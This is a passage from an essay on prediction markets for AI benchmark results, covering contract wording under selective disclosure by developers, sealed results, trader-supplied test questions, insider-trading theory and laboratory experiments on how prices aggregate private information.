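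A prediction market could itself leak private results if staff trade on them and outsiders watch the price. Developers might respond by publishing less, or by publishing sooner, before the price reveals the results. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, writing about financial markets, note that existing theory largely does not address how voluntary disclosure and trading on private information affect each other.

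### Three contracts on the same test

The wording of a contract decides how much the developer's silence matters to its price. Take an invented model that passes some test with probability 0.7. By a certain date, the developer will have published 90% of passes and 30% of failures. Unlike Dye's developer, this one sometimes hides good news and sometimes publishes bad news, which is probably more realistic. Out of 100 such models, the outcomes would be:

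| | Published | Not published | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Fail | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Now suppose that traders know all these numbers, care only about average profit, and pay no fees or interest. The fair prices of three contracts follow from the table:

| Contract | Settlement rule | Fair price | Value after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication contract | Pays $1 if the developer publishes a pass by the date | $0.63 | $0 |
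| Refund contract | As above, but buyers get their money back if the developer publishes nothing | $0.875 | Refund |
| Sealed contract | Pays $1 if the test result was a pass, which a third party reveals later | $0.70 | $0.25 |

The refund contract costs more because buyers lose money only when the developer publishes a failure. At price *x*, a buyer can expect $0.63 from published passes and 0.28*x* in refunds. The buyer breaks even on average when *x* = 0.63/0.72 = 0.875, which is the probability that a published result is a pass.

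The price of the publication contract is a good forecast of whether the developer will announce a pass, which may be useful to a journalist planning coverage or a rival planning a launch. But it gives only a lower limit on how often the model passes, since the developer may not publish every pass. A price of 63 cents would be fair for a model that passes 63% of the time if the developer publishes every pass, or for one that passes 90% of the time if the developer publishes 70% of passes. If a model passes 70% of the time and the developer goes from publishing 90% of passes to 60%, the fair price drops from 63 cents to 42, even though the model hasn't changed.

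A second contract, which pays if the developer publishes a failure, would add an upper limit on the probability of a pass. In the example its fair price is 9 cents, so the probability of a pass lies between 0.63 and 0.91. That range is wide, but a trader can calculate it without knowing anything about the developer's habits. Narrowing it requires an estimate of how many of the cases in which the developer stays silent are passes, which no contract on published results can provide.

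The price of the **refund contract** gives the chance of a pass if the developer publishes. It is useful for predicting a published result but misleading for judging the model, because it rises when the developer hides more failures. If the developer published no failures, the fair price would be a full dollar even for a model that almost always fails.

**The sealed contract** is the only one of the three whose price equals the chance that the model passes. It's also the only one that still has a useful price after the date passes in silence, when outsiders most want an estimate. By then the publication contract is worthless and the refund contract is closed. Of the 100 models, 28 remain, and 7 of those have passed, so the sealed contract should fall from 70 cents to 25.

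An employee's trade can make the price of a publication contract a worse guide to whether the model passed. An employee who knows that the model has passed, but that management won't publish before the date, should sell at 63 cents. The sale lowers the price, so outsiders who read it as the probability of passing become less accurate.

The FrontierMath contract described earlier is closest to the publication type because it depended on a reported score. Most contracts on AI benchmarks probably have to take this form, since the exchange has no access to unpublished results.

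### Deadlines mix whether with when

A publication contract can also pay nothing because the developer publishes a good result a day after the deadline. So its price depends on whether the model passes, whether the developer publishes the result, and when.

In the three-contract example, suppose half of the eventual publications come in the first half of the period. If traders have seen nothing by the halfway point, the publication contract should have fallen from 63 cents to 49, and the sealed contract from 70 to 60. Prices can fall slowly like this without a leak or bad news. The decline can also be an overreaction if the developer always meant to publish in the last week and traders didn't know.

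*Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) measures how much Polymarket prices reveal about timing, using "deadline ladders", which are groups of contracts on the same question with different deadlines. A week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, the contract on a strike by that date cost 20 cents, the one for 31 March cost 63 cents and the one for 31 December cost 75 cents. Traders thought a strike was likely within the year, though the 20-cent price alone would have suggested it was unlikely. The prices implied a chance of about 0.20/0.75, or 27%, that a strike would come by the end of February if it came by the end of the year.

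Fan and colleagues studied 282 such ladders on geopolitical conflicts and separated the information in prices about whether an event would happen from the information about when. They measured each part by how much prices improved on a simple reference forecast. Only about one eighth of the information concerned timing, and that estimate is uncertain because its margin of error includes zero. Almost all of the timing information appeared once traders already thought the event more likely than not.

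They also found that, one day before the first news report of each of 193 unscheduled events, the most heavily traded contract stood at 50 cents or more in 56% of cases. For 51 scheduled central bank decisions, traders favoured the right outcome every time. An AI developer could make its results more like these decisions by announcing the publication date in advance. The price would then no longer depend on when the results come out, but the score would still be harder to guess than an interest rate, which central banks often hint at beforehand.

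These are all geopolitical or central-bank markets. A release date is different because people at the developer choose it, and dozens of them may know it weeks ahead. Trading by people with that knowledge could in principle make prices on the timing of AI releases more accurate than prices on the timing of wars. In the geopolitical data, a small group of large accounts profited from timing, but following their trades didn't help Fan and colleagues predict events beyond what current prices showed.

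The prices in a ladder, a set of contracts on the same AI result with successive deadlines, are still useful when read together. If contracts on a published pass by September, December and June cost 20, 45 and 60 cents, traders put the chance of a published pass by June at 60%. They also see a one-in-three chance that a pass published by June will be published by September. But the June price still combines the chance of passing with the chance that the developer publishes the result. Adding later deadlines reduces uncertainty about dates, but it doesn't help with a result that the developer never intends to release.

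### Sealing a result and opening it later

A contract that settles on a sealed result avoids much of the trouble caused by a developer's silence. In the simplest version, an outside evaluator runs the test, keeps the result secret until a fixed date, and then publishes it regardless of the outcome.

A developer can also seal its own result with a cryptographic hash, a short string that a program computes from a file. The developer writes the score, the exact model version, the test settings and a long random number into a file, and publishes only the hash. On the opening date it publishes the file. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that the developer hasn't changed the result. Without the random number, traders who knew the other details could find the score early by computing the hash for each of the 1,001 possible scores from 0.0% to 100.0% and seeing which one matched.

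A sealed file also removes the doubt that Dye's developer relies on, because everyone knows a result exists. If the developer refuses to open the file, outsiders have good reason to assume the worst, but the contract still needs a rule for that case. If an unopened file counts as a failure and the developer opens 90% of passes, the contract is worth 63 cents again. If buyers instead get a refund when the file stays sealed, and the developer also opens 30% of failures, the contract is worth 87.5 cents. The price returns to 70 cents only if somebody other than the developer holds a copy and has to open it.

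The hash proves only that the file hasn't changed. The developer could still have trained on the test questions or made up the score. It could also seal 27 files for 27 variants and open only the one with the best score, so the contract has to identify a single file before trading begins. The file also has to specify the harness and reasoning effort, because Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% depending on those two settings.

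Sealing a result also creates a problem, because some people know the result during the seal while others are betting on it. If the seal lasts six months, staff at the evaluator and the developer have six months to trade on the result or tell a friend. Whether that is good or bad depends on what the market is for. Their trades would move the price towards the true result, but other traders may stop taking part if they expect to lose to people who have seen it.

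No exchange appears to have offered a sealed contract on an AI evaluation. ARC Prize's procedure for unreleased models comes fairly close, since an independent body holds the score until the model's release or shortly afterwards. But the developer still controls the release date, and if it cancels the model, traders might never learn the score.

### Letting traders supply the test

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market that does not need any disclosure from the developer. Traders bet on which of several models is best at some task and submit the questions that decide the bet. The platform puts each question to every model, and the market closes once it has collected a set number of questions.

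The design builds on a known kind of automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule. Each trader states a new probability for every outcome and later receives a payment that depends on how much better it was than the previous trader's:

payment = β × (log of the new probability of the actual outcome − log of the old one)

β sets how much money is at stake. In an evidence market, β falls whenever somebody submits a good question, and the drop funds a reward for that person. Suppose β falls from $100 to $90 in a market between two models. If the market probability is 50%, a trader who submits the question and leaves the probability alone earns $6.93. At 90%, the same contribution earns $3.25 on average, because there is less left to find out. The reward is never negative, so people with useful questions can take part without gambling.

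Traders can influence the outcome they have bet on. Someone who has put money on model A has a reason to withhold the questions that A gets wrong. Hossain and colleagues deal with this by making the settlement partly random. They draw the winner by lottery, and a model's chance of being drawn is proportional to exp(*θ*/*τ*), where *θ* is the share of questions it answered correctly and *τ* is a "temperature" that the platform chooses. A higher temperature brings the lottery closer to a coin toss, so withholding a few questions has less effect on the result.

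They prove that withholding can shift a trader's probabilities by at most the trader's share of all the questions, divided by the temperature *τ*. Raising the temperature lowers this limit, but it also brings the lottery closer to even odds, even when one model is much better. Suppose one trader holds 5% of the questions and the platform wants to limit the shift to 0.05, which requires a temperature of 1. If model A then answers 80% of the questions correctly and model B 60%, A wins the lottery only 55% of the time, so a price of 55 cents could mean that traders are nearly certain that A is much better. Even if A answered everything correctly and B nothing, A would win just 73% of the time. When no trader holds more than 1% of the questions, the temperature can drop to 0.2, but A's 20-point lead still gives it only a 73% chance.

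Hossain and colleagues answer that the questions traders submit matter more than the lottery. If traders submit every question they have, anyone can score the models on the full set and ignore who won the lottery. That seems right, though it makes the market mostly a way of paying people to build a benchmark.

Under the paper's suggested scoring rule, a question earns the number of models that fail it divided by the number that succeed. With five models, a question that only one can answer is worth 4 points, and a question that four can answer is worth 0.25. Traders would therefore look for questions on which models differ sharply, and the share of the resulting benchmark that a model gets right wouldn't show how well it does in ordinary use.

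Hossain and colleagues use a leading language model to reject wrong, irrelevant and duplicate questions. Traders who disagree with a decision can bid for the right to challenge it, put up a stake and argue their case. The model then decides again, and they lose the stake if the decision stands. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains a central point of failure. There is a further conflict of interest when it comes from a company whose own models are in the contest. Hossain and colleagues also assume that traders already have their questions and need no money or effort to find them, although experts can take days to write good test questions.

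So far the proposal rests on proofs and has not been tried with real traders. Its main limitation for selective disclosure is that the platform can question only models it can run. Once a model is public, an evidence market could fill gaps the developer left in its launch table. Before release, only the developer and its chosen testers can run the model, so the market cannot settle.

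## When prices absorb private evaluation results: the theory

The price of a contract on a hidden result reveals nothing private until somebody who knows the result trades on it and somebody else takes the other side, however well the exchange words the contract. Economists and computer scientists have worked out when both will happen, and when the price will then match what it would be if all the traders had pooled what they know.

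### Why anyone would trade with an insider

A contract pays $1 if a model passes a test. An employee of the developer and an outsider both put the probability of a pass at 0.6, and then the employee sees the result. If the employee offers to sell the contract for 50 cents, the outsider infers that the model failed, because someone who had seen a pass would not sell a contract worth $1 at that price. The outsider therefore declines, even though they had valued the contract at 60 cents before the offer. If the employee offers to buy instead, the outsider concludes that the model passed and refuses to sell.

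Milgrom and Stokey generalized this argument in 1982. One trader's gain is the other's loss, so two rational traders who start from the same beliefs and want only to make money can't both expect to profit from the same trade. They therefore don't trade, even if one of them knows the answer.

Grossman and Stiglitz described a second obstacle in 1980. If prices revealed everything that anyone could find out, nobody would pay for research, because they could learn the results from the price for free. But then there would be no research for prices to reflect. Where research costs money, prices have to stay inaccurate enough for researchers to earn back what they spend. This obstacle mainly affects outsiders, such as a research group that has to pay for the computing to run a benchmark, because an employee who learns a score at work pays nothing for it.

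Both obstacles shrink when somebody is willing to lose money on average. *Computation in a Distributed Information Market* (Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues, 2005) mentions traders with motives other than speculative gain, traders with different levels of risk aversion, and a market maker who subsidises the market. On an AI market, the first group could include people who bet on their favourite company for fun. A supplier who would lose business after a rival's launch might also accept a poor price to insure against that loss.

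### How an insider hides among other traders

In *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, Kyle (1985) worked out how an insider should trade when other people's trades help hide the insider's own. His model has one insider, who knows what the contract will be worth, and "noise traders", who buy and sell at random. Market makers see only the total of all orders. They set the price at the contract's expected value given that total, so they break even on average and the insider's profit comes from the noise traders.

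Suppose a contract pays $1 for every percentage point that a model scores. Outsiders expect 70 points, with a standard deviation *s* of 10. The noise traders' net purchases average zero, with a standard deviation *σ* of 50 contracts. In Kyle's equilibrium,

insider's order = (*σ*/*s*) × (true score − expected score)

price = expected score + (*s*/2*σ*) × (total of all orders)

Here the insider buys 5 contracts for every point of surprise, and each contract ordered raises the price by 10 cents. If the true score is 84, the insider buys 70 contracts. The price rises on average from $70 to $77, and the insider makes 70 × $7, or $490. Buying 100 contracts would push the price to $80 and cut the profit to $400.

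On average, the price moves halfway to the truth, however much noise traders trade. If they trade twice as much, the insider doubles the order and earns twice the profit, and the price is as accurate as before. So people who bet on AI benchmarks at random need not make prices less accurate, although Kyle points out that a risk-averse insider would not scale up the order in this way.

When there are many rounds of trading, the insider spreads the order across them. In the limit of continuous trading, the insider's information enters the price at a constant rate and is fully reflected by the end. The price halfway through therefore reflects only part of what the insider knows.

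Kyle's insider can wait to trade because nobody else knows the value and the closing time is fixed. At an AI developer, dozens of people may know a score and management may publish it any day, so each of them has a reason to trade sooner. Kyle also assumes normal distributions, but Ostrovsky (2012) showed in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* that this assumption isn't necessary. With one informed trader, the price approaches the true value in every equilibrium of his version of the model, including for contracts that pay either $1 or nothing. He left open whether two fully informed traders could collude to keep the price wrong and share the profits if the number of trading rounds is limited.

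### Paying for information with a subsidy

A market on an obscure benchmark may attract no noise traders. A sponsor can then pay for information through the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed and which evidence markets adapt. In its basic form, the rule uses a fixed *b*, and a trader's profit is *b* × ln(new probability of the actual outcome / old probability of it).

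With *b* = $100, suppose an insider believes that a model has passed with probability 0.9 and finds the price at 0.50. Moving the price to 0.90 means buying about 220 contracts for $161. The insider gains 100 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about $58.80, if the model has passed, and loses the $161 if it hasn't. The expected profit is 0.9 × 58.8 − 0.1 × 160.9, or about $36.80.

Now suppose the developer first publishes a strong score on a related benchmark and the price rises to 0.85. The insider still puts the probability at 0.9 but now expects to make only about $1.10 by correcting the price. A fee of one cent per contract would take 46 cents of that.

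| Price the insider finds | Insider's belief | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | $36.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | $1.10 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | $69.30 |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | $16.30 |
| 0.85 | 0.10 | $139.90 |

The drop to $1.10 is fairly harmless, since the price is already close to what the insider believes. The last row matters more for selective disclosure, because a misleading disclosure makes private information more valuable. If the result the developer chose to disclose has raised the price to 0.85 and the insider thinks the model has probably failed, correcting the price is worth almost four times as much as it was at 0.50.

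The sponsor pays only part of that. If the insider moves the price from 0.85 to 0.10 and the model has indeed failed, the insider collects about $179. Of this, $120 comes from the traders who believed the disclosure and pushed the price from 0.50 to 0.85, and $59 comes from the sponsor. The prices in between cancel when all the traders' profits are added up, so the sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last prices. For a contract with two outcomes that starts at 0.50, the loss is at most *b* × ln 2, or about $69.

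The last price in such a market is the probability the last trader stated. It combines several people's knowledge only if each trader takes the earlier prices into account. Ghoneim and Williamson (2012), in *Strategy-Proof Prediction Markets*, describe a software company that runs a market on whether a program will ship in March or June. A programmer first puts March at 80%. He then hears about technical problems, learns that the project manager is on sick leave, and sees that an earlier trader has put March at 40%. He lowers his estimate to 70% and moves the price there. If he had ignored the earlier trade, the new price would not have reflected what the earlier trader knew.

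### When each trader knows half of the answer

Suppose a developer and an independent laboratory each test the same model, and a contract pays $1 if both scores fall on the same side of a 90% threshold. Such a contract would be useful for checking whether the developer's own figures hold up. Let the four possible combinations be equally likely:

| | Independent score above 90% | Independent score below 90% |
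|---|---|---|
| **Developer's score above 90%** | pays $1 | pays $0 |
| **Developer's score below 90%** | pays $0 | pays $1 |

An employee who knows whether the developer's score is above 90% still gives even odds on the independent score, so the contract looks worth 50 cents either way. The tester at the independent laboratory reasons the same way. Neither has a reason to move the price, and neither learns anything from the other's inaction, because the other would have done nothing whatever their score. The price stays at 0.50 although the two of them together know what the contract will pay. If the developer publishes its score, the tester knows the answer and can earn $69 by moving the price to 0 or 1.

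Feigenbaum and colleagues use the reverse of this contract, one that pays when two facts differ. *Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Wortman Vaughan, 2012) gives an election version. A political analyst knows whether a candidate who wins the Iowa caucus will go on to win or lose the presidency, but not who will win Iowa. A local voter knows who will win Iowa, but not how that will affect the presidential race. Both value a contract on the presidency at 50 cents.

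The problem can persist even though two tests of one model usually agree in practice. Suppose both scores are above the threshold 45% of the time, both are below it 45% of the time, and the remaining 10% is split evenly between the two ways they can disagree. The contract then starts at 90 cents. Someone who knows only one of the scores still values it at 90 cents, whichever side of the threshold that score is on, so the price again doesn't move.

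Ostrovsky found the general condition. He calls a contract non-separable if, under some starting beliefs, every trader expects the same value whatever they have seen, even though the contract may turn out to be worth something else. All other contracts are separable. If a contract is separable, its price approaches the value implied by the traders' pooled information in every equilibrium, whatever the starting beliefs. If it is non-separable, there are starting beliefs and an equilibrium under which the price doesn't approach that value.

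In his proof, a hypothetical outsider watches every trade and updates their beliefs, which must eventually settle. If they settle while the outsider is still unsure what a separable contract is worth, at least one trader has information that suggests the current price is wrong. That trader could make at least some fixed minimum profit at any late moment, and would trade to take it.

A contract that pays $1 or nothing is separable, in Ostrovsky's sense, if we can assign points to each thing each trader might know so that the total is positive whenever the contract pays and negative whenever it doesn't. The matching contract fails this test. Its two paying combinations together use each of the four pieces of information once, and so do its two non-paying combinations. Both pairs therefore have the same total, which can't be both positive and negative.

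Most of the contracts that people trade on AI evaluations pass:

- For a contract on whether the developer publishes a pass by a deadline, the evaluation team may know the score and the communications team the date. Giving 1 point each to "pass" and "publish" and −3 each to "fail" and "withhold" makes only the paying combination positive.
- For a contract on whether developer A beats developer B, A's staff get A's score in points and B's staff get B's score with a minus sign.
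- If A also has to beat a third developer, points that triple with each step on the scale work. Each rival with score *k* gets −3^*k*, and A gets 2.5 × 3^(*k*−1).

The price of a contract on whether a score falls within a range can fail to reflect what traders know. If two teams each know the result on half of a benchmark, and the total is in the range only when exactly one half went well, both teams may be unable to move the price. A contract on whether a developer's own score is close to the official one can also fail, for example if it uses ARC Prize's 15-point limit on the gap between public and private scores.

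Feigenbaum and colleagues reached a similar result for traders who each know one yes-or-no fact. The price is sure to reach the right value only if the contract pays when a weighted sum of those facts passes some threshold. They also found that with *n* facts, such a market needs at most *n* rounds of trading, and in some cases at least half that many.

Every contract is separable if one trader knows everything. Such a trader usually exists for an ordinary benchmark score. OpenAI, for example, has a central team that collects figures from its research teams. Split information is a bigger problem for contracts that compare several organisations' private results.

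The price also gets stuck only under very particular starting beliefs. If outsiders think that the independent score has a 51% chance of being above the threshold, the developer's employee values the matching contract at either 51 or 49 cents, and their trade would in principle reveal which. Ostrovsky notes that honest traders would solve the problem after any such small change in the odds, but whether strategic traders would do so in general is an open question. The employee would also earn only about two cents from that trade with *b* at $100, so fees alone would stop it.

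Chen and colleagues suggest offering a second contract. If people can also bet on whether the developer's score is above 90%, the employee trades there, and the tester sees the price move and corrects the matching contract. The number of contracts needed can grow quickly if the organiser doesn't know who holds which facts. Suppose each score can fall in any of ten bands, and the organiser wants to know whether the bands match. Under Chen and colleagues' lower limit, guaranteeing an answer then takes at least nine independent contracts.

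If the organiser knows who holds which information, one specially designed contract is enough to reveal both results. It could pay $10 if the developer's score is above the threshold, plus $1 if the independent score is. A final price of $0, $1, $10 or $11 would then show which scores, if any, are above the threshold.

### When disclosure helps the market and when it discourages research

Publishing a result cut the insider's expected profit from $36.80 to $1.10 in the scoring-rule example, but raised the tester's profit from $0 to $69 in the matching example. Chen and Waggoner (2017) explain the difference in *Informational Substitutes*. Two pieces of information are substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable, and complements if having one makes the other more valuable. For someone deciding whether to take an umbrella, a cloudy sky and a barometer reading are substitutes, while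 temperature and dew point are complements because rain is likely when the two are close.

Suppose two outsiders run separate tests, and each test correctly indicates whether a model has passed 80% of the time. With the price at 0.50 and *b* at $100, either test alone is worth $19.30 to a trader. Once one outsider has traded, the other's test is worth only $12.70 on average. The tests are substitutes, so each outsider wants to trade first.

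With complements, every trader prefers to trade last. If each score in the matching contract instead has an independent 60% chance of being above the threshold, the trader who reveals their score first earns $1.90 on average, and the other, who then knows both scores, earns $67.30.

Chen and Waggoner prove that traders whose information consists of strict substitutes reveal it at the first opportunity in every equilibrium, while those with strict complements hold it back as long as possible. They also show that a market's sponsor cannot always find a scoring rule that turns the traders' information into substitutes. The sponsor of a market on complementary results may therefore see no price movement until just before trading closes.

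Disclosure can also leave a market less accurate than no disclosure would. Suppose one of those 80% tests costs an outside laboratory $18. At a starting price of 0.50, the test pays for itself, and the laboratory's trade moves the price to 0.80 or 0.20. If the developer first publishes weaker evidence that is right only 70% of the time, the price moves to 0.70 or 0.30. The test is then worth about $16.40, so the laboratory doesn't run it. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.21 because the market now has the developer's weaker evidence instead of the laboratory's test result.

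Goldstein and Yang have studied this effect in stock markets, where company announcements can discourage investors from doing their own research. Frenkel and colleagues described crowding out in the opposite direction, in which outside reports make managers less willing to disclose. A sponsor can restore the incentive to do research by spending more. With *b* at $200, the test is worth $32.70 even after the disclosure, so the laboratory again chooses to run it, and the sponsor's maximum loss doubles to $139.

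Partial disclosure should help most when it complements what outsiders can find out themselves. For instance, if a developer publishes its exact test settings, outsiders can reproduce the conditions that the contract depends on, which may make their tests of a public model much more informative. If the developer instead publishes a rough indication of the score, outsiders have less reason to test anything.

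These changes also affect whether a contract meets Ostrovsky's condition. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) points out that the same contract can switch between separable and non-separable when traders' information changes. It also notes that Ostrovsky's theorem covers markets in which nobody can buy more information. His own paper leaves costly research for others to study, so the theorem does not guarantee that prices will absorb private information in a market that depends on outside laboratories paying for tests.

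### Traders who gain from a wrong price

The results so far assume that traders care only about their trading profit. But an employee who owns shares in the developer may want the prediction market price to be high on launch day, and a rival may want it to be low.

Suppose an employee knows that a model has failed and finds the price at 0.50 in a market with *b* at $100. Trading honestly down to zero would earn $69, while pushing the price up to 0.90 would lose $161. Misleading the market therefore costs the employee $230 in total, so the employee will do it if a high price is worth more than that outside the market. A high price could easily be worth more than that to a company about to raise money. Another trader who knows about the failure could earn the same $230 by correcting the price, but if only a few people know and all of them hold shares in the company, there may be nobody willing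 to do so.

A bigger market makes lying more expensive. To deter someone who would gain $1 million from the wrong price, *b* must be about $434,000, and the sponsor could then lose up to about $301,000. Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, use this principle in a design for groups that first forecast the effects of several projects and then vote on them. Members might lie in the forecast to get the project they want. The penalty for a misleading forecast grows with the size of the market, so members whose personal stakes are small in comparison can gain almost nothing by lying.

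A developer that let an internal market decide whether a model was safe to release would face the same conflict, but the staff's stakes might not be small. If their bonuses depended on the launch, the market would have to be very large to outweigh those bonuses, and a play-money market probably couldn't.

Other traders can discount a bet if they know why somebody placed it. In *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, Chen, Gao, Goldstein and Kash showed that a price can still reveal all the traders' information when everyone knows that a trader benefits from a high price. A trader with good news proves it by making a bet so expensive that a trader without such news wouldn't copy it. This stops working if the others aren't sure whether the trader has such a motive, and the motive may be large. That is usually the case on an anonymous exchange, where traders can't tell an employee with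 shares from an ordinary gambler.

### Which assumptions hold for AI evaluations

| Result | Main assumptions | Fit with markets on AI evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| No trade (Milgrom and Stokey) | Same starting beliefs; profit is the only motive | Poor: people disagree, and some bet for fun or insurance |
| Gradual trading (Kyle) | One risk-neutral insider; fixed closing time; random noise traders | Mixed: several staff may know a score, and it can come out at any time |
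| Honest trades under a scoring rule (Ghoneim and Williamson) | A set order of traders; one trade each; nobody expects to lose from others' influence | Poor: people trade repeatedly and whenever they like |
| Price reaches pooled information (Ostrovsky) | Separable contract; same starting beliefs; risk-neutral traders; price measured as trading ends | Mixed: most contracts are separable, but readers want the price earlier |
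| Limit on the number of rounds (Feigenbaum and colleagues) | Everyone states their true estimate in every round | Poor: an insider profits from hiding |
| Rushing or waiting (Chen and Waggoner) | Known order of trades; everyone knows what kind of information each trader has | Poor: outsiders don't know who has seen a score |
| Large markets limit lying (Monroe and Waggoner) | Personal stakes are small relative to the market | Poor when a launch is worth millions |

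When the assumption of shared starting beliefs fails, disagreement gives people a reason to trade, which helps the insider trade without standing out. But it also makes trades harder to interpret, because a large purchase could come from someone who has seen the score or from someone who is merely optimistic about the company.

In these models, the outcome is also fixed before trading starts. Ghoneim and Williamson specify that their programmer can't affect the release date. But a manager at an AI developer can delay a release, change the harness or decide not to publish, and could bet on that decision first. The price might then predict the outcome very well, but only because the manager had arranged that outcome.

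These theorems all concern information that traders hold. If a developer forbids its staff to bet on its models and they all obey, Ostrovsky's theorem still applies to everyone else. The price of a separable contract should then approach what outsiders could work out by pooling published scores, rumours and their own tests, but it may never reflect the developer's unpublished result.

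## Laboratory experiments on markets with private information

In laboratory experiments, economists give traders pieces of private information, let them trade a contract for money, and compare its price with its known value. Because the economists know what information each trader has, they can tell how much of it the price reflects, which is hard on a real exchange, where nobody has that knowledge.

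The easiest case is a market where some traders know the whole answer, like the central team at OpenAI that collects benchmark results. Charles Plott and Shyam Sunder tested this case in 1982 by telling some traders exactly what a security would pay and telling the others nothing. After some repetition, prices revealed the answer to everyone.

Aggregating information is harder when no trader knows the answer but the traders could work it out together. In *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, Plott and Sunder (1983) studied eleven such markets, each with eight or twelve students.

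### Two clues and one price

Before each trading period, Plott and Sunder picked one of three states, x, y or z, which determined what a security would pay. They told half of the traders one of the two states that had not been picked, and told the rest the other. Anyone who had both clues would know which state had been picked.

In one market, twelve students at Caltech traded a security worth 50 francs (the laboratory's currency) in state x, 240 in state y and 490 in state z. These states had probabilities of 35%, 45% and 20%. Suppose the state is x. A trader who knows only that it is not y values the security at (0.35 × 50 + 0.20 × 490) / 0.55, or 210 francs. A trader who knows only that it is not z values it at 157. If everyone relies on their own clue, the first group buys from the second and the price settles at 210. If the price reflects both clues, it falls to 50.

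| State | Price if traders use only their own clue | Price if it reflects both clues | Average price the last time the state occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 210 | 50 | 50 |
| y | 317 | 240 | 240 |
| z | 317 | 490 | 489 |

That result is unusually clean, but the traders needed practice to reach it. In the ninth of this market's 17 periods, the state was x and the price still averaged 175. In another market, where the students had no experience, prices began to reach the right levels only around the eleventh period.

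The students did much worse when the security paid different people different amounts. In one such market, the security should have traded at 450, 310 or 590 francs depending on the state, but its price drifted upwards over the session and was about the same in every state. Plott and Sunder ran eight such markets, and in seven of them the assumption that traders use only their own clue predicted prices better than the assumption that they pool their clues.

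They again got good results, even with differing payoffs, when they replaced the single security with three, each paying in only one state. After a period or two, the security for the true state traded near its full value and the other two traded near zero. According to the version published in 1988, the theory predicted that all three kinds of market would work equally well.

A contract on a benchmark score pays $1 to whoever holds it, so it resembles the market in the table. Kalshi's set of contracts on which company will lead a leaderboard resembles the version with three securities. But a contract can be worth more to some holders than to others despite the equal payout, for instance because it insures them against a rival's launch.

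Robert Forsythe and Russell Lundholm studied why prices can fail to reflect traders' pooled information when a security pays different traders different amounts. In Plott and Sunder's markets, no trader knew what the security paid anyone else. In 1990 Forsythe and Lundholm reported that prices came to reflect the pooled information when traders had experience and knew each other's payoffs, and that neither condition was enough alone. Traders on public AI markets know the payout rule, but they don't know who holds shares in the developer.

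### Later experiments and the replication problem

For decades, economists have cited Plott and Sunder's successful markets as evidence that prices can aggregate information. But a direct replication of the key markets, reported in *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, found weaker evidence than the original. The paper also lists several studies from 2005 onwards that used single-security variants of the design and reported substantial mispricing.

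In *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues report that their own attempt at replication failed. They calculated a very low probability that the pooled-information model describes markets under Plott and Sunder's conditions better than the own-clue model does. They then combined features of the original markets in a new way and found robust aggregation. They conclude that aggregation is fragile and should be expected only in limited circumstances, a view that two decades of mixed results support.

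*Informational Price Cascades and Non-Aggregation of Asymmetric Information in Experimental Asset Markets* (Shachat and Srinivasan, 2022) reports markets in which prices had zero correlation with the security's value. Traders settled on a customary price and stayed near it, so prices weren't especially volatile. An observer who saw only the price chart might have mistaken that steadiness for confidence.

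### How much private information gets through

Most markets aggregate traders' information only partially. Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How much information is incorporated in financial asset prices?*, estimated how much of this information prices reflect, using data from 664 experimental markets in five studies, all of which recorded exactly what information each trader held. Prices reflected almost all of the public information and less than half of the private information.

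Suppose public evidence puts the chance that a model passes a test at 50%, and the traders' private information would raise it to 90% if they pooled it. A price that moves less than half of that distance stays below 70 cents. The price has moved in the right direction, but an outsider who relies on it would still underestimate the chance by more than 20 percentage points. The estimate is an average over particular laboratory designs, so it is not a suitable correction factor for a contract on FrontierMath.

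Public information can also do harm when traders give it too much weight. In *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, Ruiz-Buforn, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020) released a public signal into a laboratory market. Participants then sought less information of their own, as in the theoretical example where a developer's weak disclosure stops an outside laboratory from running its test. Prices became less informative, though mainly because traders gave the public signal more influence on the price than it deserved, and less because of the lost research.

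If traders in AI markets behave the same way, a developer's choice of headline benchmark will affect prices, because traders will give the published score full weight or too much, while prices will reflect only part of what the staff know about the unpublished scores.

### How people read silence

In theory, a developer's silence is bad news, because the developer would have published a good score. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a two-person game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and may show it to the receiver or stay silent, but may not lie. The receiver guesses the number. The sender earns more when the guess is higher, and the receiver earns more when it is more accurate.

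Under full unravelling, senders would reveal every number except possibly 1, the lowest. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and often hid low ones, and receivers who saw no number guessed too high. Senders' predictions of these guesses were accurate on average, so they had good reason to hide low numbers. Receivers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

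A market price would reflect the same error if traders were no more suspicious than the receivers. The sealed contract described earlier pays if a model passed a test, and its price should fall from 70 cents to 25 when the developer publishes nothing by the deadline. The price would stay at 70 if traders ignored the lack of disclosure, and would fall to about 47 if they made only half the adjustment.

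However, one sceptical trader may be enough to correct a bad guess in a market, whereas the only receiver in the two-person game has nobody to correct theirs. With a logarithmic market maker and *b* at $100, a trader who moves the price from 47.5 cents to 25 earns $10.70 on average. If everyone else has ignored the silence completely, the price starts higher, and moving it to 25 cents earns an average of $43.

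That trader has to know how often the developer hides failures, which is difficult to learn. The receivers learned to be more sceptical because the experimenters showed them what the senders had hidden. AI developers rarely reveal afterwards what they withheld, so people who bet on AI results get little of this feedback. Traders who are not sceptical enough about missing results also encourage developers to disclose less, if developers can judge their audience as well as the students could.

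### Traders who want the price to be wrong

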